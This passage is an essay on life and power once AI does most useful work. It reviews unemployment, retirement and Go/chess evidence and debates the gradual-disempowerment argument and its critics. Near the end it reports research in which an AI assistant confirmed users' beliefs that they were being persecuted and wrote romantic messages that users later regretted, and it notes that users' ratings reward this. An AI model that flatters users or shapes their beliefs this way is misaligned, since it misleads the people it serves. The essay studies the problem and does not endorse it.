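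The proposal is also hard to reconcile with obedience. If the man wants the finished letter, an assistant that keeps asking him questions isn't doing what he wants, and he can easily switch to one that will. Designers could let people choose the more demanding version in advance, much as people hire a trainer who won't let them stop early. But people hire trainers to get fit, and once a pill can make them fit, they would need another reason to put up with the trainer. The man has another reason to put up with the demanding assistant if he wants to be a good friend as well as to keep his friend. The assistant can influence whether he keeps wanting that, but it can't decide for him.

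## What happens to people who are no longer needed: the evidence

Arguments about a world without useful work rely heavily on imagined people, but millions of real people have lost their work or stopped needing it, and researchers have studied them for almost a century. These studies can help us find out whether people do badly when nobody needs their work, apart from the effects of losing income.

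Setting income aside is difficult because someone who loses a job usually loses a wage, a daily routine, the company of colleagues and some standing in the community at once. In the most useful studies, only one of these changes.

### A town without work

Marienthal, a settlement south-east of Vienna, depended on a single textile factory. When the factory closed in the Great Depression, most residents lost their jobs. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel describe what happened to them in *Marienthal* (1933). According to Migrant Knowledge (2020), the research team spent six months in the field and collected records on 478 families, life histories of 62 people, time sheets from 80 and meal records from 40 families.

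The men of Marienthal had more free time than ever but did less with it. The psychologist Oscar Oeser's 1939 summary of the study reports that 88 men out of 100 carried no watch, that people came late even to meals, and that very few read books or newspapers. Jahoda and colleagues classed 23 percent of families as unbroken, 69 percent as resigned, and 8 percent as broken, meaning that those families no longer looked after their children or kept up appearances. They concluded that long unemployment leads to an apathy in which people stop using even the few opportunities they still have. Many of the women had also lost factory jobs, but they still had homes and children to look after, and their days remained more structured than the men's.

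The Marienthal study is the classic evidence that people become apathetic when nobody needs their work. But the families of Marienthal were also very poor, and the most apathetic were among the poorest. Oeser notes that the low income badly damaged their health. The researchers didn't compare Marienthal with a similar town that had kept its factory, or with one where people had lost their work but not their wages. So we can't tell from the study how much of the apathy came from idleness and how much from hunger.

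### Paid work against plain cash

A trial in Bangladesh separated work from money much more cleanly. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, studied 745 Rohingya refugees, who had fled mass violence in Myanmar and whom Bangladeshi law barred from formal work. Everyone in the trial was between 18 and 45 and had been without work for at least two weeks. The researchers assigned people to three groups at random:

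- The comparison group received 50 taka a week, about 60 US cents, for answering survey questions.
- The cash group received 450 taka a week for answering the same questions.
- The work group earned 150 taka a day for an average of three days a week, which also comes to 450 taka.

The job was to record, four times a day, what neighbours of the same sex were doing. The researchers told the workers that their records would help aid organisations understand life in the camps and improve their services.

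After eight weeks, the researchers compared the groups on an index of seven measures, including depression, stress, self-worth and life satisfaction. Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the trial, *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, reports that the work group's gain over the comparison group was 0.21 units. A unit on such an index is usually one standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ, so the average gain was modest. However, Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Psychosocial Value of Employment in Refugee Camps* reports that the gain from work was about four times the gain from cash, and that workers were 21 percent less likely to be moderately or severely depressed. Two-thirds of the workers were willing to keep working without pay for a while.

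The cash was very likely enough to matter, since 450 taka was more than twice the average refugee's savings. According to the Harvard Kennedy School summary, men who received only cash became slightly more depressed, while men who worked became much less depressed. Innovations for Poverty Action reports that women gained nearly as much from cash as from work. One explanation is that a man's standing in the camps depended on providing for his family and a woman's did not, so only the men had lost a role.

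The trial is good evidence that some people need more than money, but weaker evidence that they need to be needed, because the job also gave them something to do and a reason to leave the house. To separate these effects, the researchers could have told half the workers that nobody would ever read their records. If those workers had done just as well, an invented task would be enough, which would support the defenders of games in utopia.

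### Marienthal again, ninety years later

Marienthal is now part of the municipality of Gramatneusiedl. In October 2020 the regional employment service began offering a job there to every resident who had been out of work for nine months or more. Kasy and Lehner helped design the scheme so that they could measure its effects, which they report in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025). They sorted the first 62 participants into pairs of similar people and randomly chose one of each pair to start four months before the other. They surveyed both groups in February 2021, when the early starters were in work and the others were still waiting.

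The employment service fitted the jobs to the people. Most participants went to a new social enterprise, where they did carpentry, gardening, tailoring and repairs for the municipality. Werner V., aged 60, had applied for more than 600 jobs in three years without success. He took a job at the local museum, documenting the history of Marienthal. Participants could refuse a job and keep their unemployment benefit, but nobody refused a job offered after the preparatory training.

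The table gives some of the results, on scales from 0 to 1 where higher is better. The *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least this favourable to the early starters if the scheme had no effect.

| Outcome | In the first wave | Still waiting | Difference | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.003 |
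| Social recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Activity | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Contact with other people | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Sense of collective purpose | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Structured time | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Freedom from symptoms of depression | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Social status | 0.59 | 0.60 | −0.01 | 0.61 |

The six rows from financial strain to structured time make up an index of the benefits of work, which psychologists developed from Jahoda's ideas. The index rose by 0.108. The largest contribution came from financial strain, because the early starters had about 390 euros (44 percent) more a month than those still waiting. If we drop that row and average the other five, the gain is still about 0.09. So most of the improvement was in things that aren't directly financial, although the extra money may have contributed, for example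 by letting people afford to see friends more often.

Kasy and Lehner admit that they couldn't separate the effect of the job from the effect of the income. They think the extra money is unlikely to explain such large gains, and cite research in which cash payments had little effect on people's well-being. That is plausible, but for most of these questions only about twenty people in each group gave answers, and with so many outcomes some would look impressive by chance. The *p*-values also come from one-sided tests, which count only differences in the hoped-for direction. A two-sided test would roughly double the *p*-value for well-being, putting it above the usual threshold of 0.05.

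In Gramatneusiedl, people who had started their jobs and people still waiting for theirs both rated their social status at about 0.60. When Kasy and Lehner surveyed long-term unemployed people in similar towns without the scheme, those people rated theirs at only 0.50. The people still waiting had apparently gained status before they started work, perhaps because they could tell their neighbours that they had a job starting in April. The comparison is rough, because only about a third of the people approached in the other towns answered the survey. If this is right, some of the harm of unemployment comes from what it means to be an unemployed person, and the promise of a job can undo that harm before any work begins.

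### Lottery winners and pensioners

If people suffer mainly from losing a role, those who get money without losing one should do well. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedes who had won large lottery prizes 5 to 22 years earlier and compared them with matched players who had not. The winners were more satisfied with their lives, mostly because they were happier with their finances. This effect lasted for more than a decade with no sign of fading, which counts against the popular belief that lottery winners soon adapt. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller.

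Most lottery winners keep their jobs, though people often cite them as evidence about life without work. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) found that Swedish winners' earnings from work fell only modestly. So the lottery studies mainly show that money is good for people who still have a role and can choose whether to give it up.

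Retired people are a better test, because they have stopped working. *Retirement and Subjective Well-Being* (Bonsang and Klein, 2012) followed Germans from work into retirement. Those who chose to retire were about as satisfied with their lives afterwards as before, because they were more satisfied with their leisure but less satisfied with their incomes. Those who had to retire became less satisfied with their lives. Some of them had probably stopped because they were ill, which would itself lower their satisfaction, so we can't attribute the whole difference to choice.

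Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, made a cleaner comparison in the same country by looking at unemployed people who moved directly into retirement. These people had no job before or after, so their days needn't have changed much, yet they became substantially more satisfied with their lives. *Changing Identity* attributes this to social norms, since people who retire from unemployment are no longer failing to do what others expect of them. Relief at no longer having to apply for jobs may also be part of the explanation.

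These findings are fairly consistent. Losing a role against one's will does harm that money alone doesn't repair, while leisure that people choose, or that their society respects, often does them no harm. Cash didn't restore the Rohingya men's lost role as providers. German pensioners have a respectable reason not to work. This also explains why status in Gramatneusiedl could rise before the jobs began.

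The evidence also suggests that redundancy might hurt less if everyone shared it. Andrew Clark's *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003) found that unemployed people in Britain felt less bad when more of the people around them were also unemployed. In a fully automated economy, nobody would stand out for having no job. Marienthal is a counterexample, since nearly everyone there was out of work and this was little comfort. But the people of Marienthal still thought of themselves as workers, expected to work, and felt let down by the world. They also lacked the income and respect that pensioners have. A rich society that expected nobody to work could provide both, though people would have to be respected for something other than a finished career.

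### Go and chess after the machines

Losing a job is different from learning that a machine is better at the thing you love. Lee Sedol, the South Korean Go champion, lost to DeepMind's program AlphaGo four games to one in 2016. He retired in 2019, and told the news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He later told The New York Times that he could no longer enjoy the game. He had also been in a long dispute with the Korean players' association, so AlphaGo may not have been his only reason for retiring.

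Most professional Go players carried on after AlphaGo, and they got better. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using a modern Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning. It also checked whether sequences of moves had appeared in earlier human games. The quality of human play had changed little for decades before AlphaGo, then rose noticeably. Players also tried moves with no precedent more often, and these now tended to be good ones.

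Players may have improved without becoming more creative, since an opening that a professional memorises from a program counts as new the first time a human plays it. The study also measured how well people played, not whether they enjoyed it. A player can make better moves than anyone in history and still feel, as Lee did, that she is copying someone else's answers. But the study does show that human play did not stagnate after machines mastered the game.

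Chess players have lived with superior machines for longer. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and a phone can now beat any human. Yet the website Chess.com announced in December 2022 that it had passed 100 million registered members. That figure counts accounts rather than active players, and the pandemic and a popular television series about a chess prodigy helped raise it. Still, chess shows no sign of the decline we would expect if the existence of a better player made a game pointless.

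The two games suggest that how people are affected when machines surpass them depends partly on what they wanted from the activity. Someone who plays chess to beat her friend, or to find a combination for herself, can still do so. Lee had thought of Go as an art in which the best humans were discovering something, and AlphaGo made him feel that others had already made those discoveries. Chess players can also protect their contest by banning computers, because spectators want to know which human will win. Scientists can't do the same, because a drug is just as useful to patients if a machine discovered it.

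### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematics lies between the two. Mathematicians love the work for its own sake, as chess players do, but they also want to discover things nobody knew. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its systems had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that the effort involved as many as 10,000 AI agents. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds more manuscripts. The Next Web, in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), reports that these include partial results related to two other prize problems, the Riemann hypothesis and the Hodge conjecture.

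Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician at Princeton who works on black holes, accepts that many of the claimed results are correct, but mathematicians have not yet been able to check most of them. OpenAI put many of the proofs into Lean, a computer language in which a program can check each logical step, and warns that those it hasn't formalised could contain errors. Even a proof that passes the check may not prove the result in its title, so someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the ordinary mathematical one and adds no assumptions. Klainerman cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found discrepancies between the written Navier–Stokes argument and its Lean version.

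The Navier–Stokes result is also narrower than it sounds, because the breakdown occurs in a fluid driven by a specially designed outside force. The prize rules allow this, but Klainerman thinks such flows are highly unphysical and that we can learn little about real fluids from them.

Mathematicians disagree about what this means for them. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in his prize lecture that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, supplying new conjectures and definitions as well as proofs. Hugo Duminil-Copin, an earlier medallist, said that OpenAI's release had "annihilated" his field. He expects young researchers to suffer most, and fears that people will stop sharing ideas if a company can turn them into theorems first. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown videos, has argued that there has never been a better time to go into mathematics.

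Klainerman sides with Sanderson. He thinks proving theorems was never the main point, and gives the example of equations of the fifth degree. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using roots can solve them, and almost nobody reads his proof today. Évariste Galois then explained why by studying the symmetries of the solutions, and his ideas changed the whole of algebra. One of Klainerman's own proofs about black holes is more than two thousand pages long, and he says he can think of no more important goal than finding a shorter one that shows why the result is true. He would welcome AI that could finish his proofs, because he could then spend his time on the part he enjoys most.

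This gives Klainerman two reasons to continue, and the second is more secure. The first is that he believes machines can't invent the deep concepts. Tsimerman expects them to do so soon, and Klainerman is forecasting the limits of a technology that has just surprised most of his profession. The second is that he wants to understand. A machine's explanation could help, but he would still have to do the understanding himself, so he would have this reason even if Tsimerman were right. It resembles the chess player's reason for looking for the combination herself.

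But mathematicians also need jobs, and doctoral students don't have Klainerman's long and distinguished career behind them. Students usually begin by extending other people's results, and AI can now do much of that for them. They may get a thesis without learning how to do research, or see someone else publish their idea a week after they mention it in a talk. Tristan Buckmaster, who worked with AI on fluid equations, describes pressure to release results before he and his co-author could turn the generated proofs into arguments people could read. Much of the distress in mathematics seems to be about credit, training and careers. Better rules could ease it, and Klainerman proposes a research consortium that would keep unpublished ideas confidential. It is harder to address Lee's complaint that the activity itself had lost its point.

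We should be careful not to infer too much from a few weeks of reactions by prominent people. Nobody has yet measured how many mathematicians have become discouraged, and we don't know whether they will recover. Mathematicians are also still needed for now, because the flood of manuscripts has increased the demand for people who can read them.

### Societies that still needed somebody

Everyone else in these studies also lived in societies that still needed human effort, even if nobody wanted theirs. Their experience is therefore evidence about shallow redundancy (the end of paid work), but only weak evidence about deep redundancy (the end of nearly all useful human effort).

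Deep redundancy could be better or worse for people than unemployment or retirement is today. The unemployed of Gramatneusiedl could compare themselves with neighbours who had jobs, and under deep redundancy that comparison would disappear. But some of what keeps other people going would disappear too. Pensioners can be proud of the work they did before they retired, and many of them look after grandchildren whose parents are at work. Werner V. was glad to document the history of Marienthal because the museum could use what he wrote. If a machine had already written a better history, the employment service could still have given him the task, but we can't tell from either trial whether he would have wanted it.

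Klainerman suggests that cheap robots could give ordinary people the kind of help that only aristocrats used to have, leaving them more time for family, learning, art and public service. Aristocrats are perhaps the closest historical example of a class of people who never had to work, and many of them seem to have enjoyed it. But they also owned the land, commanded the regiments and sat in parliament, so other people had to care what they wanted. People living on the output of machines would not automatically have that kind of power.

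## How people could lose influence over a world run by obedient AI

Most people today have a weaker form of the protection that aristocrats had, because firms and governments need their labour, taxes and spending. That need gives the people in charge a reason to care what everyone else wants. The reason weakens if obedient AI systems supply the labour and most of the revenue. People could then have very little say in how their world runs, even if they were richer than ever.

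### Influence, comfort and formal rights

A group has *influence* over an institution to the extent that it can change what the institution does. One voter among forty million can almost never do this alone, so this section is mostly about the influence people have when they act together, such as a country's voters or a hospital's staff.

People can lose influence while staying comfortable. In May 2024 the emir of Kuwait dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Kuwaiti citizens still paid no income tax, and most of those with jobs still worked for the state, so their daily lives hardly changed. But they had lost their main way of changing what the government did.

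Formal rights are also different from influence. A bill needs the monarch's assent to become law in the United Kingdom, but no monarch has refused it since 1708, and King Charles could hardly do so now. In 1980, the shipyard workers of Gdańsk had no vote that mattered, yet they won the right to an independent trade union by stopping work.

Philosophers disagree about whether losing influence is bad in itself or only because it puts other things at risk. In the earlier example, ten billion people live comfortably on one percent of the world's income. If whoever controls the rest will always treat them well, a hedonist would say they have lost nothing. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone else could interfere in their lives at will, even if nobody ever does, just as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. On his view, the ten billion have lost something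 important.

Whoever is right about this, we have another reason to care about influence. We rely on it to make sure that the people in control behave well, and to correct them when they mean well but get it wrong. This reason doesn't arise in the example, which assumes that the people in control always behave well.

### The argument from dependence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence without anyone seizing it. They define *gradual disempowerment* as people slowly losing influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation in all three, in contrast with a sudden takeover.

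1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without people's labour, taxes and participation.
3. AI will replace much of that labour and participation.
4. The pressure to serve people will then weaken, and whatever else these systems reward will have more effect on what they do.
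5. The three systems affect one another, so a change for the worse in one makes the others worse too.
6. So people could lose their influence over all three, perhaps permanently.

The unusual part is the second half of premise 2. We notice elections because they are meant to give people influence. Governments have also traditionally been poor and weak when their people were uneducated, sick or rebellious, but this is much easier to overlook because no large modern state has ever been able to do without its people.

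Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people's share of wealth and power shrinks, but they may still live very well. In *absolute* disempowerment, they can no longer get even food and shelter, for example because AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy. Thin success is compatible with relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment would end it, and people who had already lost their influence would find that hard to prevent.

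### From wages to political attention

The argument about the state concerns taxes, security and law. In an invented example of the tax part, a country has a national income of 1,000 billion crowns, and its government taxes wages at 30 percent and income from capital at 15 percent. AI then triples national income, but total wages fall by three-quarters.

| Billions of crowns | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
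| Wages | 600 | 150 |
| Income from capital | 400 | 2,850 |
| Tax on wages | 180 | 45 |
| Tax on capital | 60 | 427.5 |
| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 75% | about 10% |
| Extra revenue if wages rise by 10% | 18 | 4.5 |
| Extra revenue if capital income rises by 10% | 6 | 42.75 |

Automation nearly doubles the government's revenue, from 240 to 472.5 billion, so it could afford to pay everyone a decent income. But its main source of further revenue shifts from wages to capital income. Before automation, a 10 percent rise in wages brought in three times as much revenue as a 10 percent rise in capital income, so a finance minister had a selfish reason to support schools, clinics and childcare. Afterwards, a 10 percent rise in capital income brings in more than nine times as much as the same rise in wages. If the owners of data centres want cheap land and teachers want smaller classes,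 the ministry will now forecast more revenue from helping the owners.

The weakest point in the argument that people would lose influence is that a government that neglects schools may still lose the next election, whatever the forecasts say. But voters used to have other ways to apply pressure too. A strike has no effect if nobody needs the strikers' work. A government that wanted to ignore an election result used to need thousands of soldiers and police officers, some of whom would have refused to fire on their neighbours, but obedient machines wouldn't refuse. If AI systems also draft and interpret the laws, citizens may struggle to understand what their representatives are voting on.

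Losing influence in one system then makes people more likely to lose it in the others. Owners who receive most of the income can pay for lobbying, and the resulting rules may increase their income further. People who get most of their news and entertainment from AI may come to think of human officials as slow and unreliable, which makes the officials easier to replace. Remedies can also add to the problem. If the state replaces lost wages with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, people depend on the government for their income as well as their rights.

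David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told 80,000 Hours in January 2026 that citizens in this position might become something like full-time activists, because the only way to get ahead would be to persuade the government to give their group more. They could campaign more than people do today and still have very little influence if the government lost nothing by ignoring them.

### Why obedience doesn't prevent it

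People could lose influence even if every AI system obeys its operator. A bank's AI replaces the staff because the bank's owners want lower costs. A ministry's AI recommends offering cheap land for data centres because the minister asked how to raise revenue. Each operator gets what it intended, though nobody intended for people in general to lose their influence.

It also matters whom the AI obeys. In a reply to a critic, Kulveit predicted that institutions' AI systems will serve the institution's interests, even over those of the people nominally in charge. He argued that if a government's AI systems serve the state in general, human officials may end up approving decisions they no longer shape, but if the systems serve a particular person, such as the president, a republic has become something close to a personal dictatorship.

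The critic asked why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official goals, which include protecting its people. It might, since constitutions contain such goals and a government could instruct its AI systems to take them seriously. The dilemma also leaves out the possibility that the systems answer to courts and parliaments as well as to ministers, as civil servants do now. But somebody would have to set up and maintain these arrangements, and obedient AI doesn't give anyone a reason to do so.

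### Oil states and the intelligence curse

We can partly test the argument on governments that already get much of their money from sources other than their people's work. Political scientists call these *rentier states*, and most of them rely on oil. Many are rich and undemocratic and neglect their citizens, a pattern known as the *resource curse*. Kulveit and colleagues mention such states briefly. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine base their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) on the comparison, arguing that once powerful people get their income from AI instead of workers, they lose their incentive to invest in everyone else.

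Under the intelligence curse, the powerful keep their power and neglect the rest of us, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' version even the powerful could eventually lose control. It therefore needs fewer assumptions, and it has a historical parallel.

It isn't settled that oil makes countries less democratic, so the parallel may not hold. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected that many of these countries would have been dictatorships anyway. They instead followed countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to make governments more authoritarian.

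Oil states also differ greatly. Equatorial Guinea became one of the richest countries in Africa per head while most of its people stayed poor, and it has had the same president since 1979. Kuwait made its citizens comfortable but can suspend their parliament. Norway is one of the world's most democratic countries and saves most of its oil money in a public fund, from which governments are supposed to spend only about the expected real return each year.

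Norway shows that a government with a large income from oil can keep listening to its citizens. The usual explanation is that Norway was already a well-established democracy when it found oil in 1969, so voters could decide what happened to the money. This is encouraging for countries that are democracies when AI arrives. However, Norway's government has always needed its people. Most adults work, taxes on the rest of the economy still pay for most of the budget, and conscripts serve in the army. We don't know whether a democracy could survive if its government didn't need its people at all.

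The Gulf states also support a less familiar objection, that being needed doesn't give people influence unless they can organise, refuse to work and avoid being replaced. Foreign workers do most of the private sector's work in Kuwait and Qatar but have almost no political influence. Enslaved people likewise had almost none, though their owners depended on them. Being needed isn't strictly necessary for influence either, since politicians in rich democracies are afraid of pensioners even though few employers need them.

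Defenders of the argument can reply that pensioners live among workers who are their children and expect to grow old themselves. That is fair, but it suggests that people are protected by solidarity and voting habits as well as by economic need. Premise 2 is still plausible if it means only that dependence is one of several sources of influence. The conclusion should then be that full automation would remove an important protection, and that how much this matters depends on how strong the other protections are.

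### Davidson's objections

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is the most detailed criticism of the paper. He accepts that people will no longer earn wages but points out that somebody will own the machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the humans who own capital. If they earn wages, competition between easily copied AI workers may keep those wages close to the cost of running them, and governments can tax the rest. Humans would still own the capital, though ownership might become extremely concentrated.

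Kulveit replied that property and taxation depend on the state to enforce them, so people would be relying more on the institution whose incentives had changed. Another defender of the paper added that a worker who loses her savings can go back to work, while a person with no other source of income may go hungry. The same defender noted that most Americans and Canadians then could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. A third participant answered, correctly, that such rules would restrict AI systems at least as much as people. The rules make it more likely that a few humans will end up owning nearly everything, which is what Davidson expects.

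As a remedy, he suggests that the state could tax AI, give everyone a share of the proceeds, and require people to invest the money and live only on the returns. Ordinary people would then have an income that didn't depend on a new decision each year to redistribute. They would still depend on the government not to repeal the law, but taking away property that people already have is politically harder than cutting a benefit.

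Davidson expects culture to correct itself. AI systems might exploit people's weaknesses, as some apps do now, but the victims would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy the people who were flourishing. Kulveit objects that culture forms people's preferences, so whoever produces most of it has a power that consumers can't counter just by spending more. He notes that anonymous social media accounts run by people with hardly any money can influence what the richest man in the world thinks.

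Copying people who chose better probably does work against some harms. If half the parents on a street give their children an addictive AI toy, everyone will soon see how those children turn out compared with the rest. But copying works only if different choices lead to visibly different results. If citizens as a whole lose their bargaining power, there is no neighbour who kept hers to copy. Someone who hands over all her decisions to AI may even do better than the people around her. Copying therefore protects people's comfort and health much better than it protects their influence.

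Davidson also doubts that the most powerful people would let themselves lose control. A few governments and companies would probably dominate, and their leaders could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading and make a deal with each other to keep control. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

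Kulveit thinks this overestimates how far leaders control their institutions even now. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how to raise and spend it, as monarchs largely could centuries ago. A commenter replied that kings noticed they were losing this power and resisted. Charles I fought a war over it and was executed, and James II lost his throne. The commenter is right about the seventeenth century, and later monarchs gave way partly because they remembered it. One of the paper's co-authors suggested a better mechanism, in which leaders knowingly accept a bad bargain. Someone might agree to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let the machines do as they please afterwards, and rivals would then feel pressure to accept similar terms.

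For most people, however, it makes little difference who wins this argument. If a few hundred people keep control of everything, the other ten billion have lost their influence almost as completely as if no human had any. Davidson finds the mechanism much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose power while a few keep it. His objection undermines the claim that all humanity would be disempowered, but largely concedes that everyone outside a small elite could be. The distinction still affects how to respond, since people can regulate, tax or vote against a few hundred identifiable owners more easily than they can oppose a general drift towards disempowerment.

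He also argues that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that a well-aligned AI might govern much better, so refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake. He compares human control of a world with superhuman AI to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. If influence matters only as protection, and AI would protect people better than they can themselves, his argument is hard to answer. Someone who agrees with Pettit will find the comparison more troubling than reassuring. Parents may overrule a ten-year-old because she'll grow up and make her own decisions, but adults governed by AI would never get to make theirs.

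### Would people fight back?

A slow process leaves time to respond, as Davidson also points out. Jedlička (2026) objects more generally, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds up disempowerment but leave out feedback that would slow it down. In their account, he argues, society slides towards disaster with no serious opposition, although people have usually responded to big technological changes by forming movements, fighting over the changes and altering their course.

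Jedlička adds that people act on what they expect. Customers who believe their bank is about to fail will withdraw their money and may make it fail, even if it was sound. People who expect AI to take away their power might likewise cause an upheaval long before AI is able to take it. He calls such an upheaval a *social singularity*.

But resistance needs leverage, which people would be losing. Textile workers can stop a mill only if it needs them. Timing is therefore crucial, and Jedlička's point about expectations helps the optimists. If people protest early because they fear what's coming, employers and governments will still need them. He doesn't argue that the resulting conflict would end well, though, and people could easily fight each other over the remaining jobs instead of securing lasting protection.

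### How well institutions serve people now

Other critics attack premise 1. If economies and governments don't serve most people now, they have less influence to lose, and the decline may have begun long before AI. These critics often cite Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), which examined 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that the preferences of average Americans had almost no independent effect on what the government did, after controlling for the preferences of rich people and organised interest groups.

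That result is less dramatic than it sounds, because middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine in ten of those questions. Average citizens therefore often got their way, even if they weren't the cause. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that when the two groups disagreed, the middle got its way nearly half the time. But getting what you want because richer people want it too isn't influence as defined here, so the criticism still partly holds.

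Kulveit and colleagues say they don't consider present institutions just. Their argument requires only some connection between what people want and what institutions do, and a weak connection is easier to break. A commenter in the discussion of Davidson's notes went further and argued that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large part of their population, because they needed those people. But the famines under Stalin and Mao killed millions of peasants whose work both governments badly needed, so being needed is not a reliable protection either. People are therefore less secure than premise 1 suggests, which is a reason to strengthen democratic institutions before AI arrives but doesn't imply that automation would be harmless.

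### Enfeeblement and the endoscopists

People could also lose influence through *enfeeblement*, the loss of skill and judgement that comes from relying on machines. A parliament might keep all its powers and still be unable to refuse an AI-drafted budget if no member or official could tell what was wrong with it or write another.

Some of the first evidence that AI can have this effect comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies in four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to spot *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. Across 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors, the share in which the doctor found at least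 one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

A fall of six percentage points could lead to more deaths if it is real and lasts. But the researchers didn't assign procedures at random, so the patients examined without AI in the later period may have differed from the earlier ones. The season or some other change could also have contributed to the fall.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. It used a slightly different measure, the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. For experienced doctors, this was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. Less experienced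 doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, that final rate was not significantly different from their starting rate.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The margin of error for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall to roughly 23 percent, almost as bad as the Polish result. And some of the less experienced doctors did only 14 to 25 procedures in the final phase. Together, the studies suggest that relying on AI might erode a visual skill within months but doesn't always do so.

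It is hard to generalise from these doctors to whole societies. Spotting polyps is a narrow task that doctors perform many times a week, and they can practise it again if they get worse. Political judgement is harder to measure, and nobody knows how quickly people would lose it or get it back. People can also lose a skill without losing influence. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite positioning. They can still go where they want. The dangerous losses are of the skills people need to understand their situation, decide what they care about and act on it.

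### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person has false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or acts against their values. They mostly measured whether a conversation had the *potential* to cause one of these, since they couldn't see what users did afterwards. An automated tool rated the conversations so the researchers didn't have to read private messages.

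Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which could seriously distort someone's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health. In some conversations, the assistant confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages for users to send, sometimes over more than a hundred exchanges, and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users later regretted what they had sent, including one who wrote that "it wasn't me".

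Two further findings bear on whether people will correct the problem themselves. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, and the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trains its assistant to please people in the moment could make the problem worse without intending to. The high ratings are some evidence against Davidson's hope that people will see what harms them and stop, although the users who expressed regret had learned something from experience, as he would predict.

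This is useful evidence about individuals, but it isn't an independent test of the larger theory, because two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic and the other two helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study also doesn't compare its findings with the advice people get from friends, horoscopes or self-help books, some of which is also bad and flattering. And it measures whether people act on their own values, not whether institutions respond to them. A dissident who sees her situation clearly and acts on her convictions isn't disempowered in this sense, even if the government ignores her.

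Sharma and colleagues imagine someone who cares about a forest but has no time, and asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates her view, the council hears something she doesn't believe. One comment like this hardly matters, but if most residents send them, the council can no longer tell what residents want, even if it wants to know. The study didn't measure how often this happens, and a good assistant could have the opposite effect by helping people who never used to write to the council say exactly what they think. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to compare the comments with what residents believe, and then see whether the council changes its plans.

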